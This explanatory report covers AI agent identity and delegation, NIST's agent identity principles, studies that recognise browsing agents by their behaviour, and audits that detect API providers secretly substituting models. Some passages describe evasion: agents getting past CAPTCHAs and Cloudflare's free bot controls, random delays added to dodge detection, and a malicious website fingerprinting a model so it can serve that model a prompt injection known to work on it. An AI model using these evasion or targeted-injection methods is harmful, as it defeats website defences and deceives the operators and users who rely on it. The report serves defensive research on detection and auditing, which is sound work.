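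None of this helps if a thief steals the key an issuer uses to sign tokens, because the thief can then make new ones. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign attackers used a stolen signing key to forge tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. The guidance it covers, from two United States agencies, deals with protecting such keys as well as token lifetimes and revocation. Once a signing key has leaked, every relying party has to stop accepting it.

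### A verified person who may not have read the request

The customer's ID at the start of the chain may be only an email account. South and colleagues suggest that some services ask for stronger proof, such as an identity document or a "personhood credential", which shows that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. A website meant for people could then admit agents that act for verified people.

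The link to a person also matters in law. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal may have to answer for an act that an outsider reasonably believed the agent had permission to perform. South and colleagues think verifiable delegation would make outsiders less reliant on appearances. They cite a case in which a judge rejected Air Canada's claim that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. At an industry conference in 2026, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that people's current protection against fraudulent purchases by agents comes from credit card rules. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, which reports her remarks, adds that the law of delegation developed around human representatives such as estate agents.

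A signature can prove that the customer approved an order, but not that the customer read it. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to where it will earn the most clicks. The agent might make hundreds of changes within seconds. If each one needs approval, the analyst will soon start pressing "yes" without looking. Fisher (2026) raises the same worry in *Back to the Future*, a blog post for the United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, Fisher compares this habit to the way people wearily accept repeated login prompts on their phones, and warns that relying too much on approvals can weaken accountability. That seems right, because the record would show a verified person consenting to every step, and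 the customer would find it hard to dispute an order that nobody had really considered.

The usual remedy is to ask the customer for approval less often. The customer approves a range of actions in advance, which NIST's post likens to a flight plan, and the system stops the agent if it goes outside that range. South would also allow routine actions automatically and send a request to the customer's phone only for unusual ones. But someone has to decide what counts as unusual, and a customer can also approve a flight plan without reading it. A stronger identity check doesn't solve this. Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells face verification, said at the conference that an agent may be able to show that its user logged in with a valid passkey, a signing key stored on the user's device, without any evidence of what the user wanted it to do.

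### Where NIST's project stands

NIST began its work on agent identity in February 2026 with a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The draft drew around 650 replies by email, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme. He said NIST normally starts such projects when the standards are much more mature. More respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to design new ones.

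On 27 October 2026 NIST published ten principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Every agent should have its own identity, separate from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be small, temporary and revocable, and people should step in when the stakes are higher. The system should keep what an agent is allowed to do separate from what it decides to try, and log its actions where it can't change the record. For the sock order, this separation means the 50-pound limit must not depend on the model's judgement.

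NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't yet meet all ten principles. In November 2026 the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed it as seeking comments, with a draft project description still to come. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use for AI.) NIST plans laboratory demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide with worked examples.

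### Who can follow the customer

A chain that traces every order back to a person also makes that person easier to track, an objection South and colleagues raise against their own design. If customers log in through one identity provider, the provider can see which services their agents visit and build a profile of each customer. Shops could do the same by sharing and comparing the identifiers they receive.

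With pairwise pseudonyms, the provider gives each shop a different identifier for the same customer, so two shops can't match their records by ID. The shops can still match a delivery address or a card number, and the provider still sees every login. Verifiable credentials let shops check a customer without involving the provider each time, but a customer who shows two shops the same DID gives them a common identifier again. AgentDID writes its identifiers to a public blockchain and leaves privacy to future work.

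Selective disclosure lets the holder reveal only part of a credential. Without it, the shop reads the first delegation in the chain and learns that the customer is willing to spend 200 pounds, which it could use to set a higher price. With a zero-knowledge proof like those in BAID, the agent could prove that a valid delegation covers the order without revealing that amount. South regards fitting such proofs into existing identity standards and regulations as a significant challenge. Someone must also be able to identify the customer if the sock order turns out to be part of a fraud, and whoever has that power could misuse it.

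### Who decides which agents may act

A second objection is that credentials could give a few issuers power over who may use an agent. South expects that identification could lead to a two-tier web, where known agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. If most shops accept credentials from only one or two issuers, those issuers can decide whose agents get in. A student who writes a shopping agent at home might have a valid delegation from its only user and still find that every shop refuses it. South and colleagues suggest that AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could act as identity providers for their own agents. That would be easy for customers, but each company would then be vouching for agents it sells, and might have little reason to help a rival's agents gain access.

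Several competing issuers would weaken this control, provided that credentials follow a common standard and customers can switch issuers. DIDs help a little because anyone can create one without permission, but shops don't have to accept them. In AgentDID, the checking agent keeps its own list of trusted issuers, so power moves from whoever hands out names to whoever writes the lists. Small shops will probably copy a list from a large payment or security company. More issuers also give fraudsters more chances to find a careless one.

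Dropping the requirement altogether also causes problems. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, adopted a registration method that lets any program sign up by itself. South warns that this produces large numbers of anonymous clients with no accountable party behind them, and lets attackers overload a service with registrations. As a middle course, a shop could let any agent browse and compare prices, and ask for a delegation only before a purchase. This would be in the spirit of Chan and colleagues' view that services should remain open to agents without IDs. The student's agent could then look for socks anywhere, but it would still need an issuer that the shop accepts before it could buy them.

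## Experiments that recognise agents by how they browse

The student's agent has no credential that the shop accepts, and many commercial agents don't sign their requests. The shop still sees how each visitor connects, types, scrolls and clicks. In 2026 several research groups tested whether these traces reveal that a visitor is an agent, and which one. The researchers only observed the agents and didn't question the underlying models.

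### From clicks to numbers

Before a page appears, the browser sends a message to set up an encrypted connection. The message lists the encryption methods the browser supports, and the choice and order of these methods depend on the software. A tool called JA4 condenses the message into a short code that a website can compare with the codes of known programs. Each request also carries headers, which include the User-Agent string and the visitor's language. Once the page loads, a script can read the screen size, the installed fonts and the number of processor cores. Together, these details form a browser fingerprint.

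*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) used connection details, headers and browser fingerprints, but not behaviour, to distinguish six agents from one another and from people. The baseline for people came from the researchers' own computers, so it covers few of the setups that real visitors use. The study also found that features meant to hide an agent often made it easier to detect.

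The script can also record behaviour. When a visitor types "socks" into the shop's search box, it records the time in milliseconds (ms) at which each key goes down and comes up. If the K goes down at 300 ms and up at 395 ms, and the final S goes down at 510 ms, the K's hold time is 95 ms and the gap before the next key is 115 ms. The average hold time and the average gap are two features, meaning numbers that describe the session. Other features count the clicks, measure how far the page moves with each scroll, or record whether the mouse travelled to a button or just appeared on it. Every visit, long or short, yields the same list of features, so a program can compare visits. If a visitor never types, the typing features get a marker such as −1.

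A classifier learns from labelled sessions, whose source the researchers already know. Many classifiers use decision trees, which sort sessions by a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree for the shop might first check whether the visitor pasted any text. If not, it might check whether the average key stayed down for more than 30 ms, and then whether the average gap between keys was more than 50 ms. A yes to both would suggest a person, while a yes followed by a no would suggest software that holds each key down but moves to the next almost instantly. The training program picks the questions and thresholds that best separate the labelled sessions. XGBoost, a common method, builds many small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers then test the classifier on labelled sessions it hasn't seen.

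### Seven products on one website

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website and recorded seven browsing agents on it: ChatGPT Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits, split equally between booking a flight, putting keyboards in a shopping cart and replying to a forum thread. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did each task three times on their own computers. Wang and colleagues report 546 human sessions, although nine sessions per student would give 504. They computed 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features, trained XGBoost on 80 percent of the sessions and tested it on the rest.

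| Features | F1, agents only | F1, agents and people |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The browser features did worse because Atlas, Claude and Browser Use had the same browser fingerprint on a Mac. Atlas ran only on the Mac, while the other two also ran on other computers, so most sessions with that fingerprint came from Atlas. The classifier therefore labelled every session with that fingerprint as Atlas. It never confused a student's fingerprint with an agent's, but Wang and colleagues warn against expecting this in practice, because the students and agents used different computers.

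The agents' typing set them apart much more clearly.

| Visitor | How text got into a field | Average gap between keys | Average hold time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Typing | 120 ms | 97 ms |
| Manus | Keystrokes | 1.4 ms | 53 ms |
| Skyvern | Keystrokes for the last 20 characters, anything before them all at once | 9.5 ms | 11 ms |
| Browser Use | Keystrokes | 5.3 ms | 10 ms |
| Claude | All at once, or by keystrokes when told to type | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |
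| ChatGPT Agent, Atlas, Comet | Pasting | None | Only for keyboard shortcuts |

Some of these habits come from the agent's code. Skyvern's code sets a gap of 10 ms, close to the 9.5 ms that the website measured. Browser Use's code sets a gap of 18 ms and a hold time of 1 ms, but the website measured a gap of 5 ms and a hold time of 10 ms. Wang and colleagues think the browser held up some key presses and then processed them in bursts. If so, the numbers depend partly on the browser and the computer, and the same agent might look different on another machine. ChatGPT Agent was recognisable because it pasted with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

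In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions of Claude working through Playwright, a widely used tool for controlling browsers. The pointer never moved across the page in these sessions, but jumped to where the click was to happen. They trace this to Playwright, which doesn't produce the stream of small movements that a physical mouse does. Two features, the rate of mouse events and the share of clicks preceded by a jump, were enough to catch every agent session. Such a classifier detects browser automation, so it may give no evidence that an AI model is making the decisions.

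The choice of data can make a detector look better than it is. In the same study, the human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, while Claude filled in forms, read Wikipedia and did other tasks. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from the tasks. Choudhary and colleagues also tested a classifier using a single feature that caught every agent only because it labelled every visitor an agent. Its precision was 33 percent, the same as guessing with three equal groups.

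Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the task by training on two tasks and testing on the third. With behavioural features alone, F1 fell to 0.80 on the forum, 0.74 on shopping and 0.63 on flights. With browser features added, it stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. They conclude that browser features help on unfamiliar tasks. This makes sense for cloud agents, because they run on their operator's machines. Manus, for example, always reported six processor cores. But for agents on a customer's own computer, the browser features mostly reflected the test machines. The same machines appeared in training and testing, so part of the score may come from recognising them.

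The classifier also needs time to collect data, and a quick purchase could be over before its score levels off. That took about a minute of activity when it used both kinds of features, and about three minutes when it used behaviour alone.

Wang and colleagues then switched on the two AI-blocking controls in Cloudflare's free plan and tested the agents again. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents finished their tasks. The researchers' own classifier, FP-Agent, detected all seven. Fayolle and colleagues also found that some agents got past every defence the team tested, including CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools.

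The comparison favoured FP-Agent, though. It had trained on about 800 sessions from each of these agents on the same website. Cloudflare's free controls rely heavily on lists of known AI crawlers, and Manus was probably blocked because it identifies itself and appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from the servers of Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but those requests weren't essential to the tasks. Wang and colleagues didn't test Cloudflare's paid products.

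### Fourteen models in the same harness

The seven products differ in both their models and their harnesses, so FP-Agent's scores don't show whether it recognised the model or the harness. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) kept the harness fixed and changed the model. They ran 14 models in Midscene.js, which shows the model screenshots and carries out its clicks and keystrokes. Two sets of tasks involved answering questions from Wikipedia, and two involved finding products on Amazon. Each model attempted all 1,050 tasks once. A script on the pages recorded the sessions, and from these recordings they computed 41 features of behaviour. They left out browser and network details, which an agent can fake more easily.

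| Task set | Website | Average F1 | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHop | Wikipedia | 79.4% | 63.7% | 96.1% |
| FRAMES | Wikipedia | 75.3% | 52.7% | 97.4% |
| WebShop | Amazon | 74.2% | 45.4% | 93.4% |
| DeepShop | Amazon | 72.6% | 57.6% | 87.7% |

The paper's abstract gives "up to 96% F1", which is the score for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one task set. The average across models and task sets is about 75 percent, far above the 7 percent that guessing among 14 models would give, which shows that models in the same harness do behave differently. With two candidate models, F1 was about 0.97 on both task sets where Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this, compared with 0.78 and 0.74 with all 14.

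The researchers also checked whether the classifier was merely sorting models by ability, and found no clear link between a model's accuracy on FRAMES and how easy it was to recognise. UI-TARS-1.5 answered only 2 of 75 questions correctly, yet the classifier recognised it with an F1 of 90 percent. The model finished only 10 questions within the turn limit, so the classifier may have partly learned how it gets stuck.

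Recognising an agent takes a fair amount of activity. Average F1 was 0.27 after 10 events (such as clicks, scrolls and key presses), 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. The score after 100 events was close to that for a complete session.

Timing was the strongest clue, especially how long a model paused before acting and how much its pauses varied. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore tried adding a random delay between actions. A classifier trained on normal sessions then did much worse, and longer delays made it worse still. Retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of its performance, and it now relied more on where the clicks landed and how often the agent pressed keys such as Enter and Tab. When four models were told to follow the same browsing procedure, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.44, then rose to 0.96 after retraining. Both defences work only against a website that has no sessions recorded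 under the same conditions.

The results changed more when the researchers tested the classifier in a new setting. The table gives the range of average F1 scores. The harness comparison used six models and added Browser Use, a harness that gives the model both screenshots and page text.

| Training sessions came from | Average F1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The same task set as the test | 73–79% | 7% |
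| The other task set on the same website | 41–56% | 7% |
| Both task sets on the same website | 71–81% | 7% |
| The other website | 26–30% | 7% |
| The same harness as the test | 80–83% | 17% |
| The other harness | 10–21% | 17% |
| Both harnesses | 74–81% | 17% |

A classifier trained to recognise a model in one harness performed close to chance when the same model ran in the other. Training on both harnesses fixed this, but the test used the same two harnesses, so the result doesn't show that the classifier would recognise a model in a third. Some individual results were also far more extreme than the average. For Qwen3.5-27B, the classifier scored above 90 percent on each Wikipedia task set when it had trained on that set, and below 2 percent when it had trained on the other.

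To check whether the original results came from the classifier recognising the servers running the models, Lugoloobi and colleagues ran three open models under two serving programs. A classifier trained on one program and tested on the other had an F1 of 83 to 84 percent, so the server software explains only part of the signal. They didn't vary the processors or the location of the servers, both of which could change the pauses.

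All these tests were closed-set, meaning that the classifier had to choose among the models it was trained on. Open-set identification also requires detecting when a session comes from a model outside that list. To test this, the researchers left out each model in turn and measured how well the classifier separated its sessions from those of the known models. Most AUROC scores were above 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, and the best was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one of the Wikipedia sets. Seed-2.0-Lite, one of the easiest models to identify when it was on the list, scored 0.47, 0.38 and 0.46 on three of the four sets. Scores below 0.5 mean that the classifier tended to rate its sessions as more likely to come from a known model than sessions that actually did, so a shop whose list lacked Seed-2.0-Lite would tend to mistake it for another model.

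Lugoloobi and colleagues regard this kind of recognition as a security risk, because a malicious website could work out which model is visiting, show it a prompt injection known to work on that model, and show everyone else a normal page. An honest shop could use the same script as an attacker, and the agent gets no sign that it is running.

### Six frameworks and a perfect score

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, report 100 percent accuracy for a system called MARK, which combines the timing of requests, the encrypted connection, the headers and the visitor's behaviour on the page. They tested three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern), all running GPT-5.4-mini, and three agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI running those companies' own models. Each of the six went through the same seven pages 30 times. The pages held small tests, such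 as a button that appears only when the mouse is over a panel. Thirty people also went through the pages once each, and three traditional crawlers, programs that fetch pages by following links, visited the site 30 times each. The total was 300 sessions.

The researchers used cross-validation so that each session was tested once. In each of 30 rounds, the classifier trained on 29 sessions from each source and then predicted the source of the remaining sessions. This is a reasonable way to use a small sample, but every test session used the same seven pages and the same instructions as the training sessions.

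Used alone, request timing gave 86 percent accuracy, headers 82 percent, the encrypted connection 77 percent and behaviour 100 percent. The crawlers don't run the script that records behaviour, and Kang and colleagues left them out of this part. The 100 percent score therefore covers 210 sessions, 180 from agents and 30 from people.

The network evidence identified some agents well and others not at all. In 89 percent of its requests, Browser Use sent a combination of headers that a normal browser wouldn't send. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI looked nearly identical, and the classifier never correctly identified Google's from its connection or its headers. The order of encryption methods split the six agents neatly into two groups, but Kang and colleagues think this probably reflects the machines the agents ran on, because Chromium, the underlying browser, changes the order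 to suit the processor.

Some of the behavioural differences between the agents depended on the design of the test. Skyvern and the three company agents skipped the seventh and last scenario in all 30 runs, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the hidden button. MARK's behavioural features include which pages a visitor opened, so the classifier could tell some agents apart by the pages they skipped. An ordinary shop's site has no such test page, so the classifier could not use that difference there.

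The human sessions have a problem too, because all 30 people used the researchers' own laptop to keep their internet addresses out of the logs. When the classifier recognised "people" from their connection or headers, it may have recognised only that laptop. Kang and colleagues tried removing the features most likely to reveal the source, such as the JA4 code and the browser's name. F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.71 for the connection and from 0.79 to 0.74 for headers, and stayed at 1.00 for all the evidence together. The first two results are reassuring, but the third was bound to stay at 1.00 as long as behaviour alone still gave a perfect score.

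MARK can also make an early guess. After three requests, which can be as few as it takes to load one page, its average F1 was above 60 percent. This came mostly from headers and connection details, since the visitor had hardly done anything yet. A guess that uncertain wouldn't reasonably justify a shop turning customers away. Kang and colleagues suggest that the website first serve a page with nothing sensitive on it, then decide what to show next once it has more data.

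### Products, models and frameworks

The three main studies attach their labels to different things.

| Study | What the classifier names | What stayed the same | Sessions | Result on its own test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One of seven products, or a person | Website and tasks | 7,000 agent, 546 human | F1 of 1.00 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | One of 14 models | Harness | About 14,700 agent | Average F1 of 73–79% |
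| Kang and colleagues | One of six frameworks or company agents, or a person | Website, instructions and, for three of the six, the model | 180 agent, 30 human, 90 crawler | 100% accuracy |

All three studies include Browser Use, but they treat it differently. Wang and colleagues treat it as a single product, and Kang and colleagues as a framework running one particular model. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran six models in it and told them apart with an F1 of about 80 percent. A shop that recognises Browser Use therefore still doesn't know which model is running in it. If the shop is concerned that some models are easy to trick, it needs to identify the model too, which is harder, and the result may be wrong if the operator uses an unfamiliar harness.

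The product and framework studies probably have higher scores because products differ in the code that types, scrolls and clicks, and that code behaves much the same on every run. Models in a shared harness all use the same code for this, so they differ only in which actions they generate and how long they take to generate them.

None of these labels would help the shop tell a fraudster who uses Comet from an honest customer who does. A signing key that many instances share has the same limitation.

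### From one website to open traffic

These classifiers may perform worse on the shop's pages than on the test website because the pages differ. The drop from 73–79 percent to 26–30 percent between Wikipedia and Amazon gives an idea of how much worse. Lugoloobi and colleagues recommend that a site record sessions on its own pages, which would help the shop recognise the agents it had recorded.

A shop would also encounter agents that aren't on the list. FP-Agent and MARK always assign a label from a fixed set, so FP-Agent would classify the student's home-made agent as one of the seven products or as a person. The shop could add an "unknown" category, but Lugoloobi and colleagues' results show that this is still unreliable.

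The human visitors would also be more varied. Students and CAPTCHA solvers on computers don't represent people who shop on a phone, where there is no mouse to move, or who let a password manager fill in the form. FP-Agent's most important feature was the presence of a paste event, and plenty of people paste their addresses. Wang and colleagues' data had about 13 agent sessions for every human one, while an ordinary shop probably sees far more people than agents, so false alarms matter more there. The test set held only about 109 human sessions. A detector that wrongly flagged 2 percent of people would have about a one in nine chance of making no errors on 109 sessions, but at a shop with 100,000 human visits a day it would flag 2,000 people. Repeated sessions from the same students make the test weaker still.

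Agents also change over time. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint varied during Wang and colleagues' study, probably because OpenAI updated the product. Kang and colleagues didn't test MARK on later versions of the agents, and they expect its accuracy to decline as agents develop. These experiments also mostly used unmodified agents that made no attempt to disguise themselves.

Keeping a classifier up to date takes little computing. Lugoloobi and colleagues could retrain theirs in about three seconds, and it came close to its best score with about 50 sessions per model. Getting sessions with reliable labels is harder. A shop can subscribe to Comet or Manus and record as many sessions as it likes, but it can't do this with a fraudster's private agent. The agents it can study most easily are commercial products, whose makers could choose to sign the agents' requests.

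## Tests that identify the model inside an agent

Like the shop, the operator of the shopping service can't be sure which model it is dealing with. It may have chosen its model because prompt injection rarely worked on it in tests. But it reaches the model through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text, and the API provider could save money by running a cheaper model under the same name. The operator can send the API any question it likes, whereas the website classifiers relied only on observing visitors.

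Researchers check the model behind such an address, or endpoint, in three ways. They ask it chosen questions and classify the answers, compare samples of its output with output from a trusted copy of the model, or look for a marker that the developer planted in training.

### Why a model's own answer proves nothing

A model can't reliably identify itself when asked, because it can't inspect its own weights. It generates a likely reply from its training and from the system prompt, the instructions that a provider puts ahead of the user's message. A provider that swaps the model can also write "You are GPT-4o" into that prompt. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes GateScope, a test for companies that resell access to many models. GateScope leaves out questions about the model's identity because a system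 prompt can easily fake the answers.

A model can also get its name wrong without deception. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tested an endpoint that its provider offered as DeepSeek V4 Flash. The replies named DeepSeek, but the accompanying reasoning listed an instruction describing the model as trained by Google. Parikh treats this instruction as weak evidence, since models often invent instructions.

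### Asking chosen questions

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese introduced an early method in *LLMmap* (2024). The auditor asks eight questions that bring out differences between models. Software turns each question and its answer into a list of numbers, and a trained network combines the eight lists into one fingerprint. The auditor then picks the known model with the closest fingerprint. According to Parikh, LLMmap distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95 percent accuracy.

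Tracing a modified model to its parent is harder. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to look for the parents of 22 models. LLMmap ranked the right parent first for 5 of them and in the top three for 11.

Parikh gets by without a trained network, using questions such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." Most models say "lavender", but a model that once says "petrichor" tends to say it again. Parikh asked 94 models 96 such questions, eight times each, and counted the answers. To identify an endpoint, the auditor scores every known model m by adding up, over all questions c and answers a,

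log [ (n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 V) ],

where n is how often m gave answer a to question c, N is how many of m's answers to c are on record, and V is the number of different answers from all models, plus one. Suppose V is 20 and each model has eight answers on record. If model A said "petrichor" six times, its fraction is 6.1/10, or 0.61. If model B never said it, its fraction is 0.1/10, or 0.01. A single "petrichor" therefore makes A 61 times as likely as B. The 0.1 keeps one unexpected answer from ruling out a model entirely.

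| Questions, asked once each | Right model out of 94 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% |
| 10 | 54.5% |
| 20 | 78.2% |
| 40 | 92.5% |
| 96 | 98.4% |

Guessing would be right 1.1 percent of the time. In a blind test, Parikh also identified all ten models on another hosting service. When a system prompt gave the model a persona, accuracy fell from 100 to 91 percent in a test of 14 models, with 31 questions asked four times each.

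This is a closed-set method, so it always matches an endpoint to one of the models it was trained on. GateScope instead trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of 24 models, and an endpoint can match none of them. In a test on five models that were not in the training data, no classifier produced a false match. This result is encouraging, but the test was very small.

### Comparing samples with a trusted copy

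The second method doesn't need a list of candidate models. In *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), the auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, such as one run from the developer's published weights. Even the trusted copy's answers vary each time, so the auditor compares many answers from each source. The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt, both sources produce each possible answer with the same probability. The auditor rejects it only if the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

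Gao and colleagues measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In simplified form,

distance = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the endpoint's sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

In the preferred version of the test, the similarity of two answers depends on how many positions hold the same token, which is a word or piece of a word. Suppose the prompt asks for a three-word gift idea. The trusted copy answers "warm wool socks" and "warm cotton socks", while the endpoint answers "thick running socks" and "thick running shoes". Within each pair, two of the three words match, so the similarity is 2/3. The average similarity between a trusted answer and an endpoint answer is 1/6. The distance is the sum of the two within-pair similarities minus twice that average, or 2/3 + 2/3 − 2/6 = 1.

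The auditor then checks how easily chance could produce a distance of 1. If the null hypothesis is true, it doesn't matter which source an answer came from, so the auditor can shuffle the four answers into new pairs and compute the distance again. There are three ways to pair them, and the two besides the original both give −0.5, since the estimate can fall below zero when the groups are alike. The p-value is the share of arrangements with a distance at least as large as the observed one, here 1/3. An auditor who accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm needs a p-value below 0.05 to reject the null hypothesis, so this result doesn't justify rejecting it.

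With four answers, no result could be statistically significant. With ten answers from each source, there are 92,378 ways to split them into two equal groups, so a clear difference can produce a very small p-value. A larger sample also reduces random variation in the distance without removing a real difference. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4 percent against altered versions of a model.

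A provider can make detection harder by replacing the model in only some of its answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, simulated an endpoint that used an older release for 10 percent of short answers. Their test detected the substitution 19 percent of the time with 100 requests, 33 percent with 200 and 62 percent with 400.

### Honest changes that look like a swap

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the outputs differ, but not why. Many providers quantise models, which means storing the weights with fewer bits to cut running costs. The rounding slightly changes the probability of each word. On maths problems, the test proposed in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) flagged a 4-bit version of a Llama model 53 percent of the time and an 8-bit version 25 percent of the time. Whether such a flag is a false alarm depends on what the provider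 promised. Of the nine companies that Gao and colleagues examined, only two had disclosed changes of this sort.

A system prompt can change the wording of every answer while the weights stay the same. Parikh cites a study called AgentProv, where an added prompt led Gao and colleagues' test to reject honest models 67 percent of the time. Serving software can also affect test results. In the 2025 rank-test paper, the MMD test flagged one company's Mistral model every time because the company's API left out the space at the start of each answer. *DiFR* (2025) compared four providers of Llama 3.1 8B with a reference copy. One came close to its advertised 8-bit version. The other three diverged more, which could mean degraded quality or only a difference in how they format the conversation for the model.

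Mei and colleagues, who work at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, designed API-TAIL to tolerate such changes. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights, and uses them to compute how improbable each answer is. For each answer,

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation,

where surprise is the negative logarithm of an answer's probability under the claimed model. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore adjusts the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, until the scores centre on zero. Answers from another model may still stand out, so the auditor counts those with z above 3. The alarm threshold comes from running the true model under 16 to 19 honest configurations.

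With 200 requests, API-TAIL raised false alarms in at most 6.9 percent of audits on each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints. It caught 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It tolerates only the kinds of change included in its calibration. When the researchers left out settings that discourage repeated words, the false-alarm rate on the model developer's own endpoint rose to 27 percent. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones.

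Making a test more tolerant of honest configurations can also make it miss substitutions. When the researchers recalibrated adapted versions of the rank test and Gao and colleagues' test to accept the same honest configurations, neither caught any of the 10 percent substitutions in the main short-answer tests.

Tests that look for the nearest model can be less sensitive to settings. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a test flagged a small temperature change 8 percent of the time and a different model 78 percent of the time. But it flagged the same model 61 percent of the time after a change in reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering.

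### What audits of commercial services found

Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted an endpoint if it matched either the full-precision weights or a common 16-bit version, and 11 matched neither. One of the three researchers, Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this connection and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

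Later audits also covered resellers of closed models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models in places where the developers don't. They found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers and tested eight models on each of three services. LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to a different model from the one advertised. For example, it matched two endpoints sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

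That is evidence of substitution, but some of the 11 matches are hard to explain as cost-cutting. One endpoint for GPT-4o-mini matched the larger GPT-4o, and one for GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5. LLMmap may have confused similar models in these cases. On six endpoints that the researchers built, it reported a swap in 3 percent of tests where there was none and missed 5 percent of actual swaps, but that check covered only three claimed models.

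A match doesn't guarantee the same quality either. All three services passed the fingerprint test for Gemini-2.5-flash, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 percent through these services, compared with 84 percent through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with little or no reasoning.

GateScope classifies individual answers rather than whole services. When GPT-5 was accessed through OpenAI's own API, the classifier attributed 97 percent of its answers to GPT-5. At three of the nine resellers that offered GPT-5, that share was below half, and at one of them it was only 13 percent. A reseller might have mixed in other models, but altered prompts or settings could also have lowered these figures.

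*Ventor-QTest* (August 2026) compared six third-party routes to a model with the official route. All six differed from it, but the test used only 12 contexts.

In October, Parikh checked 96 endpoints for 13 open models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to different hosting companies. The first test compared each endpoint with 94 known models, and for 92 endpoints the closest match was the advertised model. A second test compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model and flagged 22, including the four that had failed the first test.

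| Audit | What it compared | Endpoints or routes that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Llama endpoints with the published weights | 11 of 31 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Shadow API endpoints with known fingerprints | 11 of 24 |
| *Ventor-QTest*, 2026 | Third-party routes with the official route | 6 of 6 |
| Parikh, 2026 | OpenRouter endpoints with 94 known models | 4 of 96 |
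| Parikh, 2026 | The same endpoints with other providers of the model | 22 of 96 |

These figures don't give a rate of fraud, because a service can fail a test for identical output and still run the right model, as 18 of the 22 endpoints Parikh flagged seem to have done. The figures also come from different markets. A shadow API hides where its answers come from, while OpenRouter names the hosting company.

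Parikh's four mismatches show how much work it takes to find the cause of one. One endpoint for Kimi K2.5 looked like the older Kimi K2, but so did other providers' copies of K2.5 once Parikh switched off their reasoning, so the reasoning setting probably explains the mismatch. Two of the four cases remain unresolved.

The fourth, an endpoint for Llama 4 Maverick, looked like Google's Gemma 4, and in two of three replies it gave Gemma 4 as its name. That alone would prove little, but the token counts also pointed to Gemma 4. Models divide text into tokens differently, and providers charge by the token. For three test messages, the endpoint charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens, the same as Gemma 4 uses, while the real Maverick uses 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was running Meta's official release but didn't address the token counts. Within a week of Parikh's report, the endpoint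 was no longer listed.

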